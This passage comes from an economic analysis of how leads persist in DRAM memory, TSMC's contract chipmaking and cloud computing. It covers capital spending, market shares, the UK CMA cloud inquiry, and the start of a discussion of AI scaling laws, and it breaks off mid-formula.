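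Samsung's mass-production methods also helped save Hynix. According to Shin, a senior Samsung engineer brought them to Hynix in 2001, and they were crucial to its recovery. SK Group agreed to buy control of the company in 2011 and renamed it SK Hynix. If creditors had insisted on repayment in 2001, they would probably have recovered little, and Samsung would have had one less rival when demand for AI memory rose sharply.

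China's CXMT is a more recent challenger with patient backers. The city of Hefei helped found it in 2016, and China's national chip fund later invested in it. CXMT based its early designs partly on technology from the bankrupt Qimonda. At the end of 2025 it applied to list its shares in Shanghai, hoping to raise 29.5 billion yuan, or about $4 billion.

CXMT's share of DRAM revenue rose from 5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). It sold 118.7 billion yuan of memory in that later quarter at a gross margin of almost 90 percent, so its gross profit was 3.6 times what it had hoped to raise from investors. High prices have made Samsung richer, but they have also given its newest competitor enough income to challenge it on a much larger scale.

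Outside money in DRAM has thus helped challengers more than the leader. Business groups, banks and governments paid for companies to catch up, while Samsung, once ahead, relied mostly on its own sales. Patient funding didn't guarantee success. Elpida failed despite government support, and after 2008 the Taiwanese makers raised money by selling shares but couldn't keep up with new technology. Timing also mattered, because ordinary lenders were most willing to fund challengers in 2006, when everyone else was building factories too, and least willing in 2008, when equipment was cheap and challengers had the most to gain from funding.

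### Fewer companies, but no permanent leader

By 2022 Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together had 94 percent of DRAM revenue, according to the Potomac Institute's *Don't Forget about Memory* (2022). The rising cost of competing explains much of this concentration. DIGITIMES's rule of thumb is that a chipmaker needs about 15 percent of world sales in its field to pay for new production processes by itself, which leaves room for six companies at most. Sutton's theory of sunk costs predicts this kind of limit.

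The limit is less strict for a company with government backing. CXMT's market share is still below 15 percent, but its growth had helped to reduce the three leaders' combined share to 87 percent by the third quarter of 2026. The market then scored about 2,750 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, well above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration and more than twice Akimitsu's figure for the use of frontier AI models. In 2015 Lee expected high costs to keep most newcomers out and the violent price swings to fade. The market stayed concentrated, but the swings continued, with all three leaders losing large sums in the 2023 slump and prices soaring in 2026.

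First place in DRAM changed with almost every generation of chips until 1992, stayed with Samsung for more than three decades, and then changed twice in 2025 by TrendForce's count, so concentration did not settle which company would lead. Samsung's long lead is strong evidence that a company can use revenue to stay ahead, even in a product that customers can easily buy elsewhere. But Samsung had less than half the market in every quarter above, and it couldn't stop SK Hynix and Micron from financing new generations of chips. When AI created demand for a different kind of memory, a company with a much smaller market share was better prepared than Samsung to supply it.

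## Contract chipmaking: how TSMC came to dominate

Contract chipmaking is a stronger example than DRAM of a lead that pays for itself. A foundry is a factory that makes chips other companies have designed. Nvidia, Apple and AMD have no chip factories, so they send their most advanced designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC took 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9 percent. The market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 5,350, nearly twice that of DRAM.

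These shares leave out the chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, defines the market more widely and expects TSMC to have 44 percent of it in 2026. But a company that needs its chips made can choose only among foundries, so the narrower measure better reflects its options.

### The cost of a new generation

Chipmakers label each generation of technology with a length in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer generation, although the labels no longer measure any particular part of the chip, and one company's label may not match another's. Each generation has needed a more expensive factory:

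| Generation | Cost of factory | Wafers a month | Cost per monthly wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nanometres (2011) | $9.3 billion | 100,000 | $93,000 |
| 5 nanometres (2020) | $17 billion | 83,000 | $205,000 |
| 2 nanometres (2025) | $28 billion | 50,000 | $560,000 |

The first two rows use TSMC's own plans for large factories in Taiwan. The last row uses the consultancy International Business Strategies' estimate for a typical factory, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the cost of a given output rose about sixfold in 14 years.

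In about 2001, when the newest generation of chips was 130 nanometres, more than twenty companies could make them. By the mid-2010s, the newest generation was 14 or 16 nanometres, and only Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries could make it, followed a little later by Taiwan's UMC and China's SMIC. At 2 nanometres there are three companies. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) describes Intel and Samsung as TSMC's new competitors.

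GlobalFoundries, formed in 2009 from AMD's former factories, stopped competing to make the most advanced chips in August 2018. It was close to producing 7-nanometre chips when it suspended the work indefinitely. Tom Caulfield, its chief executive, said fewer customers wanted to design for a new generation because doing so had become so expensive, and most preferred to get more out of existing technology. Gary Patton, its head of technology, said the reasons were financial, not technical.

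GlobalFoundries had sales of about $6.2 billion that year, and TSMC had $34.2 billion. A $17 billion factory for the next generation would have cost TSMC half a year's sales and GlobalFoundries nearly three years' worth. This is an example of Sutton's sunk-cost mechanism. GlobalFoundries' owner, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, could still have paid for the factory, but it had no good prospect of earning the money back because TSMC already had most of the customers.

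AMD moved its 7-nanometre orders to TSMC, giving the market leader one of GlobalFoundries' most important customers. GlobalFoundries has since concentrated on older and more specialised chips, and TrendForce put its market share at 3.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

### How the lead pays for itself

TSMC (2018) reported revenue of $8.49 billion for the third quarter of 2018 and a gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, of 47.4 percent. *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives revenue of $46.72 billion and a gross margin of 66.4 percent for the same quarter of 2026. TSMC's quarterly gross profit therefore rose from about $4 billion to about $31 billion in eight years.

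That profit pays for the next factories. In the first half of 2026, TSMC's operations brought in about $47 billion in cash. It spent $26.8 billion on plant and equipment and paid about $9 billion in dividends, leaving about $11 billion. These totals combine the first-quarter results in TSMC (2026) with the second-quarter results in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion over the whole year, up from its 2025 forecast of $40 billion to $42 billion, reported in Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

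No other foundry can match TSMC's investment from its own foundry sales. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC invested $15.7 billion, while the next nine foundries had combined revenue of about $13.3 billion. Samsung and Intel can draw on their other businesses, but a company that was only a foundry would need outside funding.

TrendForce's estimates show a widening gap between the two largest foundries, TSMC and Samsung. Jeong, *The 3Q Foundry Market Grew by 12%... TSMC-Samsung Gap Slightly Widened*, and a later Asia Economy report contain the earlier figures.

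| Share of foundry revenue | TSMC | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 64.9% | 9.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 71% | 6.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 72.5% | 5.9% |

Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* reports that TSMC's share reached 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Counterpoint and TrendForce use different methods, but their figures show the same trend.

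Experience strengthens the loop by raising yield, the percentage of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a wafer costs $24,000 to process and holds 300 chips. At a yield of 80 percent, each working chip costs $100, but at 50 percent it costs $160. A foundry with low yields has to charge more or accept thinner margins, and it may deliver late. It then gets fewer orders, so it has fewer wafers on which to find its mistakes.

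Customers have also supplied capital. During the 2021 chip shortage, several paid TSMC in advance to reserve capacity. Such a payment works like an interest-free loan, and customers will normally make one only to a supplier they expect to deliver. A lead can therefore make capital cheaper independently of the stock market. TSMC now earns enough to do without these payments.

Older generations of chip technology keep earning revenue for much longer in contract chipmaking than in DRAM. TSMC's 5-nanometre technology entered production in 2020 and still brought in 28 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while its 7-nanometre technology, from 2018, brought in another 10 percent, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). TSMC is also converting some 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, so some of what it spent to lead one generation helps it in the next.

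The loop is slow, though. TSMC says that a new generation now takes five to seven years from the start of development to large-scale production. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that TSMC's capacity has historically grown by less than 10 percent a year and that the company expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC ended June 2026 with $110 billion in cash and securities, but it couldn't build factories fast enough to meet demand.

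A shortage at the leader sends business to its competitors. Counterpoint Research reports that SMIC has picked up orders from overseas and that TSMC's capacity changes are pushing some orders to other foundries. TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, welcomed Intel's packaging technology as an alternative because a lack of packaging capacity was holding back TSMC's customers. But TSMC has nearly 25 building projects under way, and Wei said in October that it didn't want to leave business to others, according to 张, in *台积电法说会*.

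### How TSMC passed Intel

When Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987, its manufacturing was about two generations behind the best in the world, but it had patient backers. Taiwan's government put up about half of the capital, and the Dutch electronics company Philips supplied technology and took a 27.5 percent stake. TSMC found a market among small companies that could design chips but couldn't afford a factory.

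TSMC also invested during a slump, as Samsung had done in memory chips. Chang returned as chief executive in June 2009, during the financial crisis, and raised capital spending from $2.7 billion that year to $5.9 billion the next. The new capacity was ready when smartphone makers began ordering 28-nanometre chips in large numbers, and TSMC had most of that market for some time.

Intel was still ahead. In 2012 it began selling chips with a new three-dimensional transistor, about three years before TSMC. It also dominated the market for PC and server processors, so it had plenty of money to invest. From 2011 to 2019, the years in which it lost its lead, Intel spent roughly $100 billion on plant and equipment, compared with TSMC's $90 billion.

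| Capital spending | TSMC | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $9.5 billion | $10.1 billion |
| 2018 | $10.5 billion | $15.2 billion |
| 2022 | $36.3 billion | $25 billion |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | $23.9 billion |

TSMC pulled ahead in spending only after it had pulled ahead in technology. In this case the lead came before the money.

Intel's trouble came from its 10-nanometre generation, roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7-nanometre one. Intel tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, an unusually large increase. Chipmakers use light to print patterns on silicon, and the machines of the time couldn't print such fine patterns in one go. Intel had to build up some layers in four or more steps, and small errors in each step ruined many chips. It had planned to start large-scale production in about 2016 but didn't manage it until 2019. TSMC increased density more gradually, with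 a 10-nanometre generation in 2017 and a 7-nanometre one in 2018.

A new machine that prints with extreme ultraviolet light could do the same work in fewer steps. In 2012 Intel committed $4.1 billion to ASML, the machine's Dutch maker, to speed up development. That was about three times as much as TSMC committed, but TSMC began using the machines in production in 2019, and Intel didn't until 2023.

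Intel also missed the shift in demand to smartphones. Its former chief executive Paul Otellini said in 2013 that Intel had declined to make the iPhone's processor because Apple offered less than Intel expected the chip to cost. The cost estimate was wrong, and iPhone sales were far higher than anyone at Intel had expected. By 2014 the world was buying about four times as many smartphones as PCs, and Apple had begun to move its orders to TSMC. Phones gave TSMC revenue and a huge number of wafers to learn from each year.

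These causes are hard to separate. With a less ambitious design, Intel might have kept its lead for another generation or two, despite missing the phone market. But it wasn't short of money. From 2018 to 2020, while it was falling behind, it spent more than $35 billion buying back its own shares.

### Challengers with money

Samsung has been the best-funded challenger. In 2019 it said it would invest 133 trillion won, then about $115 billion, in chips other than memory by 2030. In June 2022 it became the first company to produce 3-nanometre chips, about six months before TSMC. According to TechInsights, devices with 2-nanometre chips from Samsung and Intel were on sale in early 2026, while the first with a 2-nanometre TSMC chip wasn't due until the third quarter.

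Samsung gained little from being first with a generation because its yields were low. Its market share kept falling, and Counterpoint Research still considers better 2-nanometre yields the key to winning advanced orders. However, Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) reports that Samsung's foundry returned to profit at the end of 2025, partly by making a component for Samsung's own high-bandwidth memory. The foundry had also won a $16.5 billion contract from Tesla that summer.

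Intel opened its factories to outside customers in 2021. Its manufacturing business lost $13.4 billion in 2024, and in August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by turning grants it had already promised into shares. Nvidia also bought $5 billion of Intel shares. This was the sort of patient capital that saved Hynix, and it went to a follower that ordinary investors might have given up on.

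Intel's results in contract chipmaking are still small. In November 2026 it signed the first outside customer for 18A, its most advanced process (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Intel did not disclose the customer or the size of the order (박, 2026, *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*). The version the customer chose was still in risk production, a trial stage before large-scale manufacturing. But demand has improved. Intel cancelled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity (James, 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*). In September, eight large technology companies were reportedly evaluating its next process, 14A.

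The United States put SMIC on a trade blacklist in December 2020, and export controls have kept it from the leading edge because it can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines. It still produced 7-nanometre chips by 2022 with older machines, and a somewhat denser version by the end of 2025. It sells mostly to Chinese customers, and the controls leave them few other places to buy advanced chips. TrendForce estimates that SMIC's revenue rose 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to more than $3 billion, which left it only half a percentage point behind Samsung in market share.

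Japan's Rapidus, founded by eight Japanese companies in 2022, is trying to enter the market with the most advanced chips. It licensed a 2-nanometre design from IBM, and the Japanese government has promised it well over a trillion yen. Rapidus made its first working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025 and plans to begin mass production in the 2027 financial year, though large-scale production with high yields is much harder than making a few working transistors. Its success would show that enough public money can create a new competitor within about five years.

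### Why rivals couldn't buy the same lead

Wei gave his own explanation in July 2026, when an analyst asked about Samsung's memory profits and Intel's government support. He said money was nice to have, but technology, manufacturing and customers' trust mattered more, and choosing a foundry was not like "buying milk from 7-Eleven". A customer has to work with the foundry to learn its process, test the chip design and prepare for production, which Wei said takes about five years. He has an obvious interest in telling investors that rivals can't buy their way in, but the records of Intel and Samsung support him.

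Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and can't fully write it down. Engineers adjust thousands of steps on each wafer, and a change to one can spoil another. Even TSMC found this knowledge hard to transfer. When it built a factory in Arizona, it blamed a shortage of skilled workers for a delay of about a year and sent technicians from Taiwan to help install the equipment.

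Tesla and SpaceX may be running into the same difficulty. They started a project called Terafab to build their own chip factories, and by October 2026 they were in talks with TSMC about working together. Wei said several arrangements were possible, but TSMC would have to run the factory. If the talks succeed, two rich newcomers will add to TSMC's capacity instead of competing with it.

Tacit knowledge can leave with the people who have it. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, joined Samsung in 2011 and helped it produce 14-nanometre chips slightly before TSMC's equivalent. He moved to SMIC in 2017 and led its work on 14- and 7-nanometre chips. SMIC had earlier settled two lawsuits in which TSMC accused it of stealing trade secrets. Even with Liang's help, SMIC's 7-nanometre chips came about four years after TSMC's, and by then TSMC had moved on to a newer generation. The ban on extreme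 ultraviolet machines can't explain all of that delay, because TSMC's first 7-nanometre chips didn't need them.

Customers trust TSMC partly because it sells no phones or processors under its own name, so they can show it their designs without helping a competitor. Apple bought its early iPhone chips from Samsung, whose phones competed with the iPhone, and then moved to TSMC. Intel has a similar conflict of interest with AMD and other processor designers.

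TSMC also limits how far it uses its market power. Wei said he envied memory makers' gross margins, which reached 86 percent in 2026, but argued that TSMC's customers couldn't survive if it suddenly charged four or five times as much. Such prices would also give them more reason to help Intel or Samsung. But TSMC may be growing bolder. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that people in the supply chain heard the company assert its bargaining power more openly in its October results call.

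TSMC's lead required capital, but capital alone wasn't enough. GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing leading-edge chips when it couldn't justify the cost, and every company still making them spends tens of billions of dollars a year or has government backing. Samsung and Intel had enough money to keep competing but lacked the yields and customers to win. Customers' trust also protects TSMC more than it would a frontier AI developer, because changing foundries can take years, while many businesses can change AI developers quickly.

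### Dependence on governments

TSMC comes close to market dominance as defined earlier. Its share is rising, its margins are high, and several former rivals have given up on making the newest generations of chips. Intel and Samsung can still fund a challenge to TSMC, but largely with money from their other businesses or from the state. TSMC's market position hasn't given it power over governments.

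In May 2020, the United States changed its export rules so that foundries using American technology needed a licence to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Huawei was one of TSMC's two largest customers and accounted for about 14 percent of its revenue in 2019. Because of the rule, TSMC, a Taiwanese company, stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020.

The United States has also persuaded TSMC to build more factories there, through subsidies, pressure over tariffs and demand from American customers. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona grew from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion in July 2026. It expects its overseas factories to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later. A reduction of 3 points would have been about $1.2 billion of gross profit in the second quarter of 2026. Demand is probably part of the reason for the investment,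 as TSMC says, but the cost suggests that it wouldn't have chosen these locations for efficiency alone.

Akimitsu argues that the main danger of such a chokepoint is the loss of supply, not a higher price, and that governments contest it with export controls and industrial policy. TSMC could do enormous damage by refusing to make chips for a country. But the governments of Taiwan and the United States can exert power over its factories, which depend on ASML's machines and American design software and equipment. Taiwan also restricts which technologies TSMC may take abroad. In the Huawei case, a government decided who could buy the chips, and TSMC had to comply.

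## Cloud computing: how rivals cut into Amazon's lead

Many of the advanced chips TSMC makes end up in the data centres of cloud providers, whose customers can run a website or train an AI model without owning the machines. Infrastructure services supply processing, storage and networking, and platform services, such as databases, help customers build and run programs on that infrastructure. Amazon created the modern form of this business in 2006 and had an unusually long head start.

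### Where scale helps and where it stops helping

A large provider buys servers in bulk at lower prices and can spread the cost of designing its own chips over more machines. It also wastes less capacity, because some customers are quiet while others are busy. Suppose each customer needs 100 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and customers' needs vary independently. The provider keeps enough servers to cover two standard deviations above the average:

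| Customers | Average demand | Servers needed | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 | 99% |

The first hundred customers bring most of the gain, and the next 9,900 add only eight percentage points. Real customers are often busy at the same hours, so no provider gets near 99 percent, but the benefit of size levels off in a similar way. Lack of scale is therefore a serious problem for a small provider but a minor one for the third-largest. Arthur's model also allows competing technologies to coexist when the benefit of size levels off.

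A wide range of services attracts customers who want to buy everything in one place, and once customers have chosen a provider, they find it hard to leave. Providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out of their systems. Amazon's standard US list price has long been up to 9 cents a gigabyte, about four times the price of storing it for a month. A program written for one provider's database may need rewriting for another's, and staff have to learn a new system. But these obstacles hinder Amazon just as much when it tries to win customers from Microsoft and Google.

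### Twenty years of market shares

Amazon Web Services (AWS) began renting out storage in March 2006 and processing power that August. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said in 2018 that a company with a new idea is lucky to get a two-year head start, and that AWS had seven years without a like-minded competitor. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, went on sale in 2010, but Microsoft didn't make ordinary virtual machines generally available to rent until 2013. Google's virtual machine service finished its trial phase the same year.

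The market was still small then. Providers' quarterly revenue passed $6 billion in about 2015, when AWS, Microsoft, IBM and Google together took well over half, according to Mission Critical's *Quarterly Cloud Service Revenues Top $6B As Growth Rate Increases*. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Keeps Growing at Over 40%* reports that two years later quarterly revenue had doubled to $12 billion and Amazon was still gaining share. By the third quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue was $168 billion.

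| Share of cloud infrastructure spending | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | 33% | 18% | 8% |
| Third quarter of 2022 | 34% | 21% | 11% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 28% | 21% | 14% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% |

These are all estimates by the market research firm Synergy. The 2025 figures come from Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) and TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, and the latest from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). In 2024 Synergy changed how it counts Microsoft, so the first two rows aren't strictly comparable with the others.

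Amazon lost share, but the combined share of the three leaders rose until recently. On the newer count, it went from 61 percent in the third quarter of 2023 to 63 percent two years later, then slipped back to about 61 percent in 2026 as newer companies grew.

Amazon's cloud business kept growing quickly throughout. AWS had revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39 percent more than a year earlier, but the market grew by 55 percent. Synergy's figures imply that Amazon and Google each won about 21 percent of the additional spending and Microsoft won about 17 percent. (Synergy rounds its market shares, so each of these estimates could be off by about two points.) Amazon's share of new spending was therefore well below its 29 percent share of the market. In the urn model, feedback that weak does not produce a monopoly.

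Google has narrowed the gap fastest. Its cloud revenue of $30.7 billion in that quarter roughly matched AWS's revenue five quarters earlier. A year before, Google had been about four years behind by the same measure. The comparison slightly understates Google's lag because its figure includes office software.

### Money from search and software

In the year to June 2010, when Azure went on sale, Microsoft made an operating profit of $24 billion, mostly from Windows, Office and other established software. Analysts estimated that AWS would have revenue of about $500 million that year. Microsoft was behind in cloud computing, but it had far more money than Amazon to invest in it.

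Google's cloud business lost roughly $20 billion from 2018 to 2022 and made its first quarterly profit in early 2023. An independent company with those losses would have needed investors who believed in its plans. Alphabet could cover the losses with money from search advertising and still make an operating profit of $41 billion in 2020, the year the cloud business lost the most. Investors couldn't see how large the cloud losses were until Alphabet published them in 2021.

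The stock market also contributed little to Amazon's early lead. Amazon did not publish AWS's results until April 2015, nine years after the launch. Investors could guess that the business was valuable but couldn't price its lead with any precision. AWS funded its growth with money from its own customers and the rest of Amazon.

Price wars were also a poor way for Amazon to protect its lead, because its wealthy rivals could afford them too. In March 2014, Google cut its prices for processing by about a third and for storage by about two thirds. Amazon announced large cuts the next day, and Microsoft followed within a week. Smaller providers struggled to keep up. Rackspace, an early rival of AWS, turned to helping customers manage their cloud services, and Hewlett-Packard closed its public cloud in January 2016.

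Having a rich parent company didn't guarantee a cloud provider's success. IBM was one of the four largest providers in about 2015, but by the third quarter of 2026 it had only around 1 percent of the market. Unlike IBM, Microsoft had the advantage that most large companies already used its software and had contracts through its sales staff.

AI has since given all three leaders a reason to invest much more. In Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3*, chief analyst John Dinsdale says new capabilities raise demand and revenue, which "enables more investment in underlying technologies". This is the capital feedback loop, but Dinsdale was describing the major providers as a group. In February 2026, Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion that year and Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, although Google's cloud business was about half the size of AWS. Some of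 that money was for other uses, such as warehouses or Google's own AI research, but Alphabet could still match most of Amazon's spending without first matching its cloud revenue.

### The British inquiry

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. According to the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025), AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of infrastructure services in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, while Google had 5 to 10 percent. Platform services were less concentrated, with Microsoft at 20 to 30 percent and AWS at 10 to 20 percent.

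These ranges imply that AWS and Microsoft alone contribute between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for infrastructure, enough to reach the US threshold for high concentration. Akimitsu puts the cloud layer at only 1,410, about the score for a market split equally among seven companies. The CMA's narrower market is the better guide to British businesses' choices, because a customer in London gains little from the size of a provider in China.

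The CMA found that fewer than 1 percent of customers switch provider each year. Satisfied customers would also stay, so this doesn't prove that customers are trapped. But the CMA also found that egress fees and technical differences discourage customers from switching or using several providers, and that many customers think doing so isn't worthwhile. Large customers are more likely to use several clouds, though they still tend to spend most of their money with one.

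Amazon's loss of share is consistent with low switching because the market has been growing so fast, doubling in the two years to the third quarter of 2026. A provider can keep every customer and still lose share if its rivals win more of the new business. In a market that had stopped growing, the same barriers to switching would protect the leader much better.

AWS and Microsoft had both earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for several years. The cost of capital is the return investors require for the risk they take, and strong competition should push returns down towards it. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that prices 5 percent above the competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million a year.

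The CMA found that neither free credits nor discounts for committed spending were harming competition at the time. It was more critical of how Microsoft licenses software such as Windows Server and SQL Server. AWS and Google can pay a higher wholesale price for some of these products than the retail price Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. Part of Microsoft's gain on Amazon may therefore have come from its power in the older software market, and customers may have benefited less than the narrowing gap suggests.

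As a remedy, the CMA's inquiry group recommended that its board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal designation that lets the CMA set rules for a company's conduct. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful” cloud dominance* reports that both companies objected. Microsoft said the market had never been so dynamic and that the recommendations left out Google, one of its fastest-growing competitors. Amazon said the inquiry had disregarded clear evidence of strong competition.

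Google's rise since then supports part of Microsoft's reply. The CMA expected the leading positions of Microsoft and AWS to last, but within about a year their combined worldwide share had fallen by four percentage points. However, much of the new demand came from AI, and the CMA had treated computing for AI developers as a separate business with few customers. An ordinary British company that kept its records in one cloud may not have found it any easier to switch to another.

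In March 2026 the board of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) chose voluntary changes by Amazon and Microsoft over a formal cloud investigation. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the two companies offered to drop the fees for moving data out of their clouds for UK customers who were switching, lower them for those who used several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, so it opened an investigation into the company's business software in May.

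By October the CMA had concluded that AWS and Microsoft could still do more to improve customers' choice, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reports that the CMA might then take up cloud licensing, among other subjects. More than three years after the inquiry began, the CMA had obtained lower fees but had imposed no binding rules on either company's cloud business.

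### Entrants that borrowed

The AI boom brought in CoreWeave, which began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and then started renting out Nvidia chips for AI. Unlike earlier challengers, it had no profitable parent, so it borrowed. Lenders provided $2.3 billion in August 2023, secured by its chips, and agreed to lend another $7.5 billion in May 2024. Its cloud revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in about two years.

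CoreWeave typically first signs a customer to a contract to pay for computing power for several years, even if the customer doesn't use it. A subsidiary then borrows against the contract and the chips, and repays the loan from the customer's payments. A fixed contract with a rich customer eases the problem in Bolton and Scharfstein's theory, because lenders can mainly judge whether the customer will pay, rather than judging the managers.

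The arrangement leaves CoreWeave dependent on a few customers, and Microsoft alone supplied 62 percent of its revenue in 2024. CoreWeave would also struggle to absorb a setback, because in the third quarter of 2025 it made an operating profit of $52 million and owed $311 million in interest.

Oracle is a much older company with a profitable database business, but its plans came to require more money than it earned. In September 2025 it disclosed $455 billion in contracted future revenue, and its shares rose 36 percent in a day. Much of that revenue depended on OpenAI, which had reportedly agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds that month. In February 2026 it said it would raise another $45 billion to $50 billion during the year by borrowing and selling shares. By then its share price had fallen by about half from its September peak, so raising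 the same amount by selling shares would dilute existing owners much more.

OpenAI needs outside money, so its promise to Oracle is weaker security than a promise from Microsoft would be. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, Oracle might lose the revenue it was counting on and would still have to repay its lenders.

By the third quarter of 2026, Oracle had 4 percent of the cloud market, up from 3 percent a year earlier, and CoreWeave had 2 percent. Their combined cloud revenue was about $10 billion a quarter, more than the whole market's in 2015. Borrowing thus created real capacity, and AI developers could get computing power without relying entirely on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also own stakes in some of those developers.

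The entrants have done less to open the rest of the market. The CMA found that renting out AI chips is no substitute for other cloud services, and a business that wants databases and office systems can't easily get them from CoreWeave. Some of the entrants' growth also helps the established providers. When Microsoft rents chips from CoreWeave, it can serve more customers without borrowing money or owning the equipment. If demand falls, Microsoft can let the contract end, while CoreWeave is left with older chips that may rent for much less.

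Haranas reports that Dinsdale expects many of the newcomers to find it very hard to make a profit and some to merge or be bought. Their data centres would probably stay in use under new owners, as Elpida's factories did under Micron. If the three largest providers bought the newcomers, debt would have paid for new capacity without creating lasting competitors. Oracle is more likely than CoreWeave to survive independently because it has other sources of profit.

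### Why three companies can last

The leading providers have kept the same order for years, but the gaps between them have changed a lot. In 2019, Amazon had a larger share than Microsoft and Google combined. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft and Google together had 35 percent, while Amazon had 26 percent.

Amazon would find it hard to recover that ground with lower prices. A 10 percent cut across all its services would have cost AWS $4.6 billion in that quarter, while Google could have matched it for $3.1 billion. Both parent companies could bear such losses for a long time, so Amazon couldn't count on outlasting Google as Samsung outlasted Qimonda and Elpida. Amazon would also give the discount to many customers who were unlikely to leave anyway.

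Large customers have reasons to keep more than one provider in business, including protection against failures and better negotiated terms. But the cost of a worldwide network of data centres keeps most newcomers from offering a full range of services. The leading companies can therefore keep earning high returns without attracting enough new rivals to compete those returns away.

AI may weaken one of these barriers. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work needed to switch providers or use several at once. That would make the three leaders' market shares less secure, but customers would still have few other providers to choose from unless someone could pay for rival data centres.

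## How much AI capability money buys, and how long the lead lasts

In the last two links of the capital feedback loop, a developer has to turn the computing power it rents from these cloud providers into a better model, then stay ahead of rivals doing the same. Ten times the money doesn't buy a model that is ten times as good, and any advantage it buys shrinks as rivals learn the same methods.

### Scaling laws

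In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text. Loss fell smoothly as they used more computing, roughly in proportion to the amount of computing raised to the power −0.05. Researchers call this kind of regular relationship a scaling law.

Training with ten times the computing power cuts loss by about 11 percent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Cutting it by another 11 percent takes another tenfold increase. If the first model cost $100 million to train, the second would cost $1 billion and the third $10 billion, unless computing got cheaper.

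Loss is an imperfect guide to what a model can do for a customer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for tasks such as solving science problems and writing code that works. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives examples from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored much lower, 137 against 149.

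The two measures have also moved at different speeds. Cotra and Denain (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Measures of capability didn't speed up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why.

For the question of leads, a scale of capability is more useful. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 test scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They assumed that

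score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

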